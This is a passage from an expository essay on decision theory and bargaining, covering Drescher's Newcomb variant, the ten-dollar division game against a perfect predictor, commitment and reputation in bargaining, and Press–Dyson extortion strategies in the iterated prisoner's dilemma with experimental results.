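The weakness is that Demski's chooser has to choose its policy at the right time. It can't choose at the very beginning, because the inductor's first probabilities are close to arbitrary and may not reflect the predictor's reliability. If it waits too long, the inductor will have worked out the prediction, and the chooser is back in Drescher's trap. The right moment depends on how fast the predictor is, and Demski left open whether there is any principled rule for finding it. In a comment on the post, Richard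 Ngo suggested adding an even earlier stage of the inductor, but that stage would also need a stopping time.

Demski himself called the method "just a dirty trick" that gives no insight into the problem. That seems fair as a judgement of the theory, since the method works by keeping the chooser ignorant for the right length of time and doesn't explain how a chooser should treat a prediction it already knows. The method is more useful as practical advice for building a chooser, because a designer often has some idea of how much computing power the likely predictors have.

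### Whether the problem is fair

Any method of choosing does badly if someone punishes people for using it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* gives the example of a "mind police" that destroys anyone it judges to be using a particular decision theory. Nobody takes this as evidence against the theory. Writers on decision theory therefore often restrict their comparisons to fair problems, where the payoff depends on what choosers do, or would do, and not on how they decide.

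Newcomb's original problem is fair in this sense, because the predictor treats all one-boxers alike. Drescher's variant isn't quite fair, because in the example with 1,000 steps, a chooser who takes one box after 200 steps gets a million, while one who does so after 500,000 steps gets nothing. Chris Leong asks whether the problem is fair in the title of a post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page.

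But the weak predictor fails to reward long calculations only because it can't follow them, and every real predictor has some limit of this kind. In the tournament of programs that read each other's code, a program too complicated for its opponents to analyse could likewise miss out on cooperation it would have returned. A theory that excluded all such cases as unfair would have little to offer players with limited computing power. The same handicap appears when two players divide ten dollars and one can predict the other. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* connects this game with Drescher's problem.

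A better argument that the problem is unfair concerns the axioms in the formal model. The predictor there can prove that the chooser's axioms are consistent, but the chooser can't prove the same about the predictor's. Giving each party an axiom that the other's system is consistent would not fix this. Each system could then prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a system of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent. So if both systems are consistent, at most one can prove that the other is.

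### Whether the poorer chooser is irrational

All of the remedies assume that a chooser who leaves with $1,000 has made a mistake, which causal decision theorists deny. Opponents have long asked them why they aren't rich if they are so rational, a question David Lewis discussed in his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?". *Newcomb University* lists several standard answers, including that causal reasoners usually have only poor outcomes available, so picking the best of them is no embarrassment. In Drescher's variant, the chooser who found box B empty took $1,000 rather than nothing, while the one-boxer took $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available.

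The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this position against Yudkowsky and Soares in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He accepts that it can be better to be irrational, and that with transparent boxes almost all one-boxers get $1 million while most two-boxers get $1,000. But which group does better depends on the comparison. Among people who see a million in box B, those who take both boxes leave with more, and the same is true among people who see that box B is empty. One-boxers do better only if the comparison also counts how often each group finds the million in box B.

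Schwarz agrees that this wider comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build a successful chooser. But the answer still depends on the chooser's environment, since someone might offer worse options to anyone who follows functional decision theory. He also gives an example in which nobody sets out to punish the theory's followers. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably never have been born. He would rather exist unhappily than not exist, so under the theory he should have children, and he has a worse life than a causal reasoner would.

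Another of Schwarz's objections applies to a chooser that has simulated its predictor. Functional decision theory requires the chooser to consider what would happen if the theory's recommendation were different, which means supposing that a mathematical function has an output that it doesn't have. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement, including that box B contains a round square. Schwarz knows of no good account of how to reason from suppositions like this. A chooser that has calculated that the predictor expects it to take both boxes needs such an account to work out what would follow if the same program had given another answer. Demski's method avoids this problem by choosing the policy before the chooser knows the program's output.

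Schwarz would build a causal reasoner who cares about other people, because such a reasoner does well in many ordinary situations where selfish ones do badly. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such cases practically never arise in a world like ours. That may be true of people, but it is less clearly true of computer programs that can read each other's code. *When to take one box, when to take two* allows that the right decision may differ between an artificial chooser and a human.

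All sides of the dispute agree that someone who can still influence the prediction should become a person who takes one box. Causal decision theory recommends this because the change would cause the predictor to fill the box. A chooser about to meet Drescher's predictor should therefore adopt a one-box rule short enough for the predictor to check, and keep to it after learning what box B contains.

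## Dividing ten dollars with a perfect predictor

Drescher's chooser ends up with $1,000 because it can work out what its predictor did. The same kind of loss occurs in a much simpler game about dividing ten dollars, in which one player can foresee the other's move perfectly and gets one dollar while the other gets nine.

### A nine and a one

Soares and Fallenstein describe the game in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) and credit it to Slepnev's 2011 post *Example decision theory problem*. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. For example, players who write 4 and 3 get $4 and $3. Otherwise, neither player gets anything.

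One player is a person, and the other is a program that follows updateless decision theory and can simulate her completely. She doesn't know how the program works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that it will predict whatever she writes and choose its number accordingly, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1.

Nine is the most she can safely ask for. If she writes any number *n* from 0 to 9, the program's best response is 10 − *n*, and she collects *n*. If she writes 10, the program gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to choose 0, the only response that lets her collect.

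Any two numbers that add up to exactly 10 form an equilibrium, so the rules don't favour her. Her advantage is that the program's number depends on hers, and not the other way round. Slepnev told a reader who asked that this isn't the ultimatum game, because both players write a number. But because the program predicts her number, it is in the position of the receiver in that game, who can only respond to an offer. Soares and Fallenstein compare her position to a first mover's, and find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm a player.

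### One fact about the program

The person couldn't simulate the program, and she doesn't need to. She relies on an abstract prediction that the program will give a best response to whatever number it foresees her writing. But she has heard only that the program predicts well, which doesn't guarantee that it will respond this way. An excellent predictor can still refuse to write 1, in which case her 9 earns nothing. In the story, her guess about how the program will use its foresight happens to be right.

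Slepnev had earlier listed the game among open problems in the discussion below *Another attempt to explain UDT*. He called it the "stupid winner paradox" because two superintelligent players would presumably settle on $5 each, while an ordinary person playing either of them can demand $9. Another participant found this unsurprising. He read the problem as stipulating that the weaker player is a rock with $9 written on it, and that the stronger player has to take the rock as it is.

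Thirteen years later, Wei Dai replied that the weaker player isn't a rock, because she chose 9 by reasoning about her opponent. This seems right, because someone who learned that the program always refused a 9 would write a smaller number, while the rock would still demand $9. Dai considers the problem unsolved. The obvious remedy is a player that doesn't treat its calculations about its opponent as settled, but he thinks nobody knows how to build one without creating other difficulties.

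The person's advantage also depends on the program being able to predict her. Suppose she tosses a coin that the program can't foresee, and writes 9 for heads and 5 for tails. The program can write 1 and get $1 for certain, or write 5 and get $5 half the time, which is $2.50 on average. It therefore writes 5, and she also averages $2.50, instead of the $9 she would have got by predictably writing 9. The program writes 1 only if it thinks the probability of a 9 is above 0.8, since writing 5 then earns it less than $1 on average. A coin was the only defence against a predictor in matching pennies, but in this game it costs the person most of her winnings.

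### Chicken and commitment

Game theorists know this situation from Chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver most wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. The ten-dollar game becomes a version of Chicken if the players may write only 1 or 9:

| | Other writes 1 | Other writes 9 |
|---|---|---|
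| **Write 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 9 |
| **Write 9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

Writing 1 corresponds to swerving in Chicken, because a player who foresees that the other will write 9 does best to give way. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player who foresees that the other will defect does best to defect too, so nobody can gain by being seen to defect.

If neither player can predict the other, the game has an equilibrium in which each writes 9 with probability 8/9. Both write 9 in 64 games out of 81, and they average $1 each. If one player could make the other certain of facing a 9, the first would earn $9 every time. In the 1960s, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a driver who creates the same kind of certainty by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver.

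The economist Thomas Schelling had already analysed such commitments in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956). One of his examples is a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. He could make an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he would refuse. A seller who sees the bet has to choose between $16,000 and no sale. But if the seller has made a similar bet against accepting less than $18,000, the house stays unsold, even though both would have gained from a sale.

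The person in the ten-dollar game gets the benefit of a commitment without giving up any options. She could still write 5 at the last moment, but the program simulates her and correctly predicts that she won't. Against a human opponent, who can't observe her reasoning, she would need a commitment like the buyer's bet.

In an exchange with Dai about the prisoner's dilemma, Yudkowsky allowed that a piece of cardboard with a move written on it "goes first", in the sense that no prediction can change its move, but pointed out that it can't adapt to a more complicated situation. Two pieces of cardboard marked 9, for example, would get nothing from each other when dividing ten dollars.

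The other difficulty is that someone has to decide what to write on the cardboard. If that person writes 9 because predictors give way to a 9, the number depends on how predictors behave. A predictor that knew this might have good reason to behave differently.

### A predictor that refuses unequal splits

Suppose the program has a fixed policy. If the person writes 5 or less, it writes the number that brings the total to 10, and if she writes more than 5, it writes 5. The table gives the person's payoff first.

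| Person writes | Program gives way | Program refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

A person who knows about this policy does best by writing 5. The program gains $4 from each person who switches from 9 to 5, and loses $1 on each person who still writes 9. If a share *k* of its opponents would switch, refusing earns the program an average of $5*k* per game, compared with $1 for giving way, so refusing is worthwhile if more than one opponent in five would switch.

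The person in Soares and Fallenstein's story wouldn't be one of them, because she has heard nothing about such a policy. She would write 9, and both players would get nothing. The program has to make its policy known in advance, so it needs to be readable too, at least in this respect. She could then learn that it never accepts less than half without having to simulate it.

People often have a disposition like this. In laboratory ultimatum games, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, many people reject offers of less than a fifth of the money, even though this leaves them with nothing. A proposer who expects such rejections has a reason to offer more.

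Refusing every time is harsher than necessary. In 2013, Yudkowsky suggested that a player facing an unfair demand should only make sure that the other side gains less on average from that demand than from a fair one. In the ten-dollar game, the program could respond to a 9 by writing 1 55 percent of the time and 5 otherwise. The person would then average $4.95 from writing 9, slightly less than she would get from writing 5. Against people who write 9 regardless, the program would average 55 cents, while it would get nothing if it always refused.

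Soares and Fallenstein's updateless program can already refuse blackmail in some situations. They describe a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher can predict the program perfectly and will release the virus only if quite sure that the program will pay. A causal reasoner would pay once the virus was out, because $100 million is less than $150 million, so it gets blackmailed. In a simplified version of the case, the updateless program finds a proof that refusing leads to no blackmail, and refuses.

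The same program gives in to the person because it predicts her and she doesn't predict it. The researcher's decision depends on a prediction of what the program will do, so the program can prove that refusing affects that decision. The person has only a general belief about the program. Like Drescher's chooser, the program treats its prediction of her choice as fixed, so it doesn't evaluate whether she would have written 9 if programs like it were known to refuse.

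Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to refuse a demand for $9 once the other player has settled on it. David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to carry it out. Ten years later, in "Assure and Threaten", he no longer accepted this for failed threats, because someone who carries one out ends up worse off than if they had never made it. By that standard, the program should take its dollar. But if others know that it will always take the dollar, its threat to refuse won't deter anyone.

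On the view Schwarz defends for Newcomb's problem, the program's $5 would show that its policy was good to have, but not that turning down a dollar was ever the right choice.

### Nine-writers in a population

Suppose members of a large population play the ten-dollar game in random pairs, and types that earn more become more common. Some players, called 9-writers, always write 9. Others, called adapters, recognise the other player's type, write 1 against a 9-writer, and split 5–5 with each other. The equal split is an assumption, because two players who each respond to the other could settle on any pair of numbers that adds up to 10.

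If a share *x* of the population are 9-writers, their average payoff is 9(1 − *x*), since they get nothing from each other. Adapters average 5(1 − *x*) + *x*, or 5 − 4*x*. The two payoffs are equal when *x* is 0.8. Below that, 9-writers earn more than adapters, so they spread until they make up 80 percent of the population, and everyone then averages $1.80. In 64 percent of games, two 9-writers meet and both get nothing. A population of only adapters would average $5.

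Players who always write 5 can keep the 9-writers out. Against a 9-writer, they lose the dollar that an adapter would have accepted, but the 9-writer also gets nothing. If a share *f* of the population always writes 5 and the rest adapt, a rare 9-writer averages 9(1 − *f*), which is less than 5 if *f* is more than 4/9.

However, adapters benefit from this protection without taking the losses that 5-writers take against 9-writers. Suppose half the population always write 5, 49 percent adapt and 1 percent write 9. The 9-writers average $4.41 and die out. But the 5-writers average $4.95 and the adapters $4.96, so the 5-writers decline slightly relative to the adapters. If new 9-writers keep appearing, the share of 5-writers may eventually fall below 4/9, and then 9-writers can spread.

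In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) studied a similar contest between obstinate players, whose demands don't depend on the opponent, and sophisticated players, who adapt. If the size of the sum is known, evolution in his model favours obstinate players who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. In an earlier version, Ellingsen (1995) called their strategy "fair" because they accept any share of at least half and reject anything smaller.

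Adapting becomes more useful when the sum varies. Suppose it is equally likely to be $10 or $6, and adapters can see which. Two players who always write 5 get nothing when the sum is $6, so they average $2.50 each. Two adapters can split either sum equally and average $4 each. In Ellingsen's model, more flexible behaviour tends to appear when the sum is uncertain enough. But flexible behaviour also attracts greedy opponents, and some bargaining then ends in conflict.

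The equal split may be less stable than these results suggest. In *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) simulated a population of Ellingsen's two kinds of player, in which agents copied successful strategies and occasionally changed strategy at random. Earlier theory predicted that such populations would reliably converge on equal splits, but theirs departed from them for long periods. They attribute the instability to the players who adapt. A gradual shift from 5-writers to adapters, as in the example above, would cause the same instability.

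Khan's *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining* (2018) models players who look at a random sample of past demands and respond by some rule. In this model, a population can be stable only if everyone acts as though they were built to make the same demand, even if their rules respond to the sample. The only stable demand is half, and it is only weakly stable, meaning that a newcomer with a different rule may do as well as everyone else but can't do better.

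### Dispositions that others can partly read

The adapters in these examples always recognise a 9-writer, which is more than real people can do. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier considered people whose dispositions are "translucent", meaning that others can judge them more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty. He compared two types. Straightforward maximisers always make the choice that benefits them most at the time, while constrained maximisers cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return.

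Suppose both types play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Two constrained players recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward player exploits a constrained one with probability *q*, and otherwise both defect. If a share *r* of the population are constrained, the average payoffs are:

- constrained: *r*(1 + 2*p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)
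- straightforward: *r*(1 + 4*q*) + (1 − *r*)

The constrained players do better if *p*/*q* is greater than 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*). If they make up half the population, they have to recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as a straightforward player deceives them. If they make up a tenth, the ratio has to be above 6.5. A disposition to cooperate can therefore be an advantage even if others can't read it perfectly, but it needs to be easier to read when it is rare.

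The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions make dispositions readable in this way. A person who blushes when lying is easier to trust, because blushing is hard to control. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan later tested how well strangers can judge each other. After talking for half an hour, students predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance, but still made many mistakes.

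Frank argued that a population can settle at a mixture of honest people and cheats, rather than becoming entirely honest. If nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking, and cheats can prosper. As cheats become more common, checking becomes worthwhile again. He also applied the argument to bargaining, where someone known to resent unfair treatment can expect better offers.

In the ten-dollar game, suppose an adapter sometimes mistakes a 9-writer for another adapter and writes 5. If adapters recognise her 60 percent of the time, she averages $5.40 against them. At 50 percent she averages $4.50, less than the $5 she would get from an equal split. To do better than an equal split, she needs them to recognise her in more than five games out of nine. But adapters would treat anyone else who looked equally stubborn the same way, so players who would really give way have a reason to look stubborn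 too.

### Rational players who act stubborn

The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled this kind of imitation in 2000. As Sanktjohanser summarises their model, each bargainer has a small probability of being a "behavioural type", who makes a fixed demand and never accepts less. The others are rational but can pretend to be behavioural types by making the same demand. If the two demands add up to more than the sum available, both bargainers wait, which leaves both worse off, until one gives in and takes what the other's demand leaves.

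Suppose two people are dividing $10, both demand $6, and the money loses 1 percent of its value every second. Someone who gives in immediately gets $4, so waiting a second costs 4 cents. If the other person gives in first, the one who waited gets $2 more. Waiting therefore breaks even if the other person has a 2 percent chance of giving in each second. In the equilibrium, rational players give in at random moments, at the rate that makes the other side indifferent between waiting and giving in.

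The longer a person holds out, the more likely they are to be stubborn. If 5 percent of people are stubborn to begin with, every rational player in this example will give in within about 150 seconds. By then the $10 has shrunk to about $2.20. Only two people who are both stubborn will wait longer, and they will never agree.

Asking for more weakens a player's position in this model. Suppose Ann demands $9 and Bob demands $6. Bob would get $1 by giving in, so waiting costs him 1 cent a second, and he gains $5 if Ann gives in. A 0.2 percent chance each second that Ann gives in is enough to keep him waiting. Ann would get $4 by giving in, so waiting costs her 4 cents a second, and she also gains $5 if Bob gives in. Bob must therefore give in at a rate of 0.8 percent a second to keep her waiting.

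Bob gives in four times as fast as Ann, so his continued refusal is much stronger evidence of stubbornness than hers. A rational player gives in once certain that the other never will, so both players' reputations for stubbornness must reach certainty at the same moment. If each has a 5 percent chance of being stubborn, this requires Ann to give in at the very start about 89 percent of the time. If she doesn't give in then, Bob can conclude that there is a 47 percent chance she is stubborn, which is high enough for her slower-growing reputation to reach certainty when his does.

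If stubborn people are very rare but make a wide enough range of demands, the division approaches one that depends on how patient the two bargainers are. When they are equally patient, each gets half. The person who writes 9 against the perfect predictor does much better because the predictor is certain from the start that she will write 9. Bob only suspects that Ann is stubborn, and she can convince him only by waiting while the money shrinks.

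In 2015, Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Steven Lehrer published a laboratory test of Abreu and Gul's model. Pairs of participants first announced their demands. If these were incompatible, they entered a second stage in which either side could give in, and delay reduced both sides' earnings. The experimenters included computer players programmed to make a fixed demand and never give in, which let them control the kind of stubbornness participants might meet. Such players can represent people who follow a rule of thumb or who committed themselves before the bargaining began.

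Participants imitated the programmed players by making the same demands, as the model predicts. Some instead opened by asking for only what a stubborn opponent's demand would leave, much as the predictor writes 1 against a 9. But participants made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts, and they took longer to reach agreement. Some may have been stubborn themselves. The experimenters controlled the number of stubborn computers, but not how many people would refuse to give way or how many such people the others expected to meet.

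## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the bargaining games, a stubborn player had to convince the other side that they would never give way. In 2012, the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found a class of simple strategies that can force an unfair division in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most researchers had assumed that no simple strategy could do this. Their extorter remembers only the last round, has no model of the opponent, and chooses its moves with four fixed probabilities.

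### Four probabilities

The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for the cooperator. A player's surplus is the amount by which their average score exceeds 1, the score for mutual defection. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that an extorter can force the relation

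*x* − 1 = χ(*y* − 1),

where *x* is the extorter's long-run average score, *y* is the opponent's, and χ is an extortion factor of the extorter's choosing. In their example, χ is 3. The last column of the table gives the extorter's four probabilities.

| Last round | Extorter's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Extorter's surplus minus 3 × opponent's | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
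| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 (22/26) |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 (13/26) |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can count cooperation by the extorter as 1 and defection as 0. These numbers work because the average change in that count from one round to the next is exactly 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. If both players have just cooperated, the count goes from 1 to an average of 22/26, a change of −4/26. In the second row, it goes from 1 to 13/26, a change of −13/26. In the third, it goes from 0 to 7/26, and in the last it stays at 0.

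The count can't keep rising or falling, because it always lies between 0 and 1. Over a long game, the changes must therefore average out to zero, and so must the numbers in the fourth column. The extorter's average surplus is therefore three times the opponent's. The opponent's moves affect how often each row occurs, but they can't alter the changes within the rows. After *N* rounds, the expected average of the fourth column is at most 26/*N* points from zero, or 0.026 points after 1,000 rounds.

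This argument follows a short proof in Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). Press and Dyson call these strategies "zero-determinant" because their own proof sets a determinant to zero. For another factor, the extorter recalculates the fourth column and multiplies it by a small positive number, φ, to get the changes. With a factor of 3, φ can be at most 1/13, because a larger value would require a negative probability in the second row.

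Tit for tat is the special case with a factor of 1 and φ = 1/5, so it forces equal scores. Other strategies of the same kind fix the opponent's score at any chosen value from 1 to 3. For example, a player who cooperates with probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 in the four situations holds every opponent to an average of 2. However, players can't fix their own scores this way.

A player who can't derive the four probabilities can still use them with a pack of 26 numbered cards. Each round, the player draws a card and cooperates if its number is at most 22, 13, 7 or 0, depending on the last round. The card then goes back in the pack. Press and Dyson discovered the strategies with help from a computer. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, Press recalled that his program to search for stable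 strategies kept crashing. It crashed wherever a player's strategy had no effect on that player's own score, which he had assumed was impossible. He showed the results to Dyson, who sent him the general equations a day later.

### An opponent who merely adapts

An opponent can't change the ratio of the two surpluses, only their size. These are the long-run scores against the extorter in the table:

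| Opponent | Extorter's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin every round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Against an opponent who always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. The extorter therefore averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, and the opponent averages 21/11, the most it can earn against the extorter. The surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, as the factor of 3 requires.

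Press and Dyson call an opponent an "evolutionary player" if they keep adjusting their play to raise their own score, without considering what the extorter is doing or why. Suppose such an opponent starts by always defecting, then tries cooperating once and loses 1 point. The extorter has a 7 in 26 chance of cooperating in the next round, and if it does, it cooperates for two rounds on average while the opponent defects. Each of those rounds gives the opponent 4 points more than mutual defection. On average, cooperating once therefore gains the opponent 4 × 2 × 7/26 − 1, or about 1.15 points, and gains the extorter three times as much, so the opponent learns to cooperate more.

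Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who improved in small steps against an extorter with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the opponent ended up with the highest score available, 1.59, and the extorter got 3.94. They didn't prove that small improvements always lead there. Increasing the factor raises the extorter's best possible score toward 4.33 but lowers the opponent's toward 1, which leaves the opponent hardly any reason to cooperate.

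### An opponent who expects the extorter to give way

An opponent who realises that the extorter has a strategy, and might change it, can either accept a surplus of 0.91 per round or defect until the extorter offers better terms. If the opponent defects, the extorter loses 2.73 per round, three times as much as the opponent loses. Press and Dyson describe this opponent as having a theory of mind, and compare the situation to an ultimatum game.

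Suppose the opponent refuses for 100 rounds, and the extorter then agrees to cooperate fully. By refusing, the opponent has earned about 91 points less than it would have by giving in. Mutual cooperation earns it 1.09 points per round more than giving in, so it is better off after another 84 rounds. If the extorter never changes, the opponent doesn't recover the 91 points.

Press and Dyson advise an extorter to leave the strategy running and stop watching if the opponent adapts its play but has no theory of mind. If the opponent does have a theory of mind, the extorter should stay and watch for signs of refusal. A theory of mind helps the opponent only if the extorter is paying attention, because an extorter who has visibly stopped watching is committed to the strategy, and an opponent who understands this will do best to cooperate.

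An unbending opponent can reverse the roles. Tit for tat forces equal scores, while the extorter forces its own surplus to be three times the other's. Both conditions can hold only if both surpluses are zero, so the two players end up defecting forever. An extorter who cared about its score would then do better to cooperate with tit for tat and earn 3 a round. *Outlearning extortioners* argues more generally that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

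### What a longer memory can and cannot do

Press and Dyson proved that remembering more rounds gives a player no advantage against someone who remembers only the last one. Suppose an extorter's opponent uses a complicated rule based on the last thousand rounds, and this rule leads them to cooperate 60 percent of the time after both players have cooperated. The opponent could instead cooperate at random 60 percent of the time in that situation, and do the same with the right percentages after the other three possible outcomes of a round. Because the extorter's next move depends only on the last round, both players' long-run scores would stay the same.

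Changing strategy quickly doesn't help either, because the proof of the linear relation assumes nothing about how the opponent chooses. Press said on Edge that the economist Drew Fudenberg found the result about memory unsurprising. In a game where nothing carries over from one round to the next, a player has a reason to consider the past only if the other player does.

Press and Dyson conclude that the player with the shortest memory in effect sets the rules of the game. This doesn't mean that a short memory is an advantage. A player who always cooperates uses no memory, and an opponent who also uses none can score 5 points against them every round by always defecting.

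The theorem also doesn't cover how a player finds the right short strategy. Press and Dyson note that working out the percentages requires playing or simulating the game for long enough to observe them. If you don't know whether your opponent is an extorter or someone who always defects, you can't find out by defecting, because the two behave identically once the extorter has started to defect. To tell them apart, you have to cooperate several times in a row and count the responses. An extorter with the probabilities above still has about a 4 percent chance of responding to all of your first ten attempts with defection, so you need to remember more than one round to judge whether to keep cooperating.

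A player's memory also matters when the opponent remembers more than the last round. For example, a player who remembers just the last round will have trouble exploiting the automaton that cooperates only after a password of 20 moves.

The theorem has another limit in populations, where a type also has to do well against itself. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that the theorem doesn't cover this case. A player with a long memory can be replaced by a one-round player only if the opponent remembers just one round, which isn't true when two players with long memories meet.

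### Students against extorting programs

An extorter's earnings depend on whether people adapt as the theory assumes. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this with 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, with payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents. The experimenters didn't tell the students how many rounds there would be or whether they were playing against a person or a computer.

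Two of the programs were extorters, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and the other two were generous. If the opponent always cooperates, it and the generous program each earn 30 cents a round. If the opponent sometimes defects, both earn less, but the strongly generous program's earnings fall three times as far below 30 cents as its opponent's, and the mildly generous program's fall 1.5 times as far.

| Program | Students | Program's cents per round if the student always cooperated | Program's actual cents per round |
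|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 33.1 | 20.8 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 30.0 | 23.5 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 30.0 | 23.7 |

The extorters earned more than the students they played against, as the theory guarantees. Judging by their total payments, students facing strong extortion averaged about 12.8 cents a round. But the generous programs earned 18 percent more than the extorters, because students cooperated in 68 percent of rounds with the generous programs and 34 percent with the extorters. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

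Each ten-percentage-point drop in a student's cooperation with the strong extorter cost the student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard this refusal to cooperate as costly punishment, driven by a wish for fair outcomes. They doubt that the students simply had too little time to learn, since the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives to cooperate. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

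A simpler explanation fits part of the evidence. Students cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program had cooperated, but only 22 percent of the time after it had defected. Extorters defect more often than generous programs, so someone who mostly copies the other player's last move will cooperate less with an extorter, even without noticing the extortion or intending to punish it. The experiment shows that the students didn't adapt fully, but it is weaker evidence that they understood what the program was doing.

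### What the students knew

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, got the opposite result by changing the length of the game and what the players knew. They used the same strong extorter and strongly generous program with 256 students at Zhejiang University. Half the students played at least 500 rounds and the rest at least 60, after which the game had a 10 percent chance of ending each round. The experimenters told half the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program, and the others only that it was fixed. Each of the eight combinations of program, game length and information had 32 students.

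| | About 60 rounds | About 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Told it was a computer program** | No significant difference | Extortion earned more |
| **Told only that it was a fixed opponent** | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |

In the long games where students knew they faced a program, the extorters averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous programs averaged 2.26. Half of the extorters averaged more than 3, which a generous program can never do. The linear relation implies that students averaged about 1.65 against the extorters and 2.75 against the generous programs.

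These students did adapt, raising their cooperation with the extorter from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extorters averaged 3.13, still well short of the 3.73 that full cooperation would have given them. The students who didn't know they faced a program became less cooperative with the extorter as the long game went on.

The short games without that information gave the same result as the German experiment, so differences between the two groups of students probably don't explain why the studies disagree. Extortion was profitable only when the games were long and the students knew about the program.

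Time matters because the extorter responds at random, so players need many rounds to learn that cooperating raises their payoff. The information matters for at least two possible reasons. People may care less about fairness when they play against a machine. They may also see no point in punishing a fixed program, which can't learn from it. Only the second reason corresponds to Press and Dyson's distinction between an extorter who is still attentive and one who has left a fixed strategy running. The experiment doesn't separate the two reasons, because students learned from the same sentence that the opponent was a computer and that it was fixed. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a human with a fixed strategy would have the same effect.

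People also try to extort each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that players succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion caused cooperation to break down.

Unequal power also helps extorters. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power because they could replace a partner. Among these players, the 13 who behaved as extorters earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 cents for the 16 who didn't. The extorters' partners earned only 16.1 cents. The stronger players chose whether to extort, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

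### Extorters among their own kind

Press and Dyson's "evolutionary player" is a single opponent who learns. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected on Edge that such a player adapts but doesn't evolve, since evolution takes place in populations. Extorters in a population also have to play each other, and they do badly in those games. If each forces its own surplus to be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero.

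The table compares the extorter with win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and changes it after scoring 0 or 1. Each entry is the row player's long-run average score.

| | Against the extorter | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Extorter** | 1 | 2.36 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 1.45 | 3 |

The extorter beats win-stay, lose-shift in every match between them, by 2.36 to 1.45. But win-stay, lose-shift has the higher score in both columns, so it earns more on average in any mixture of the two types, and the extorters die out.

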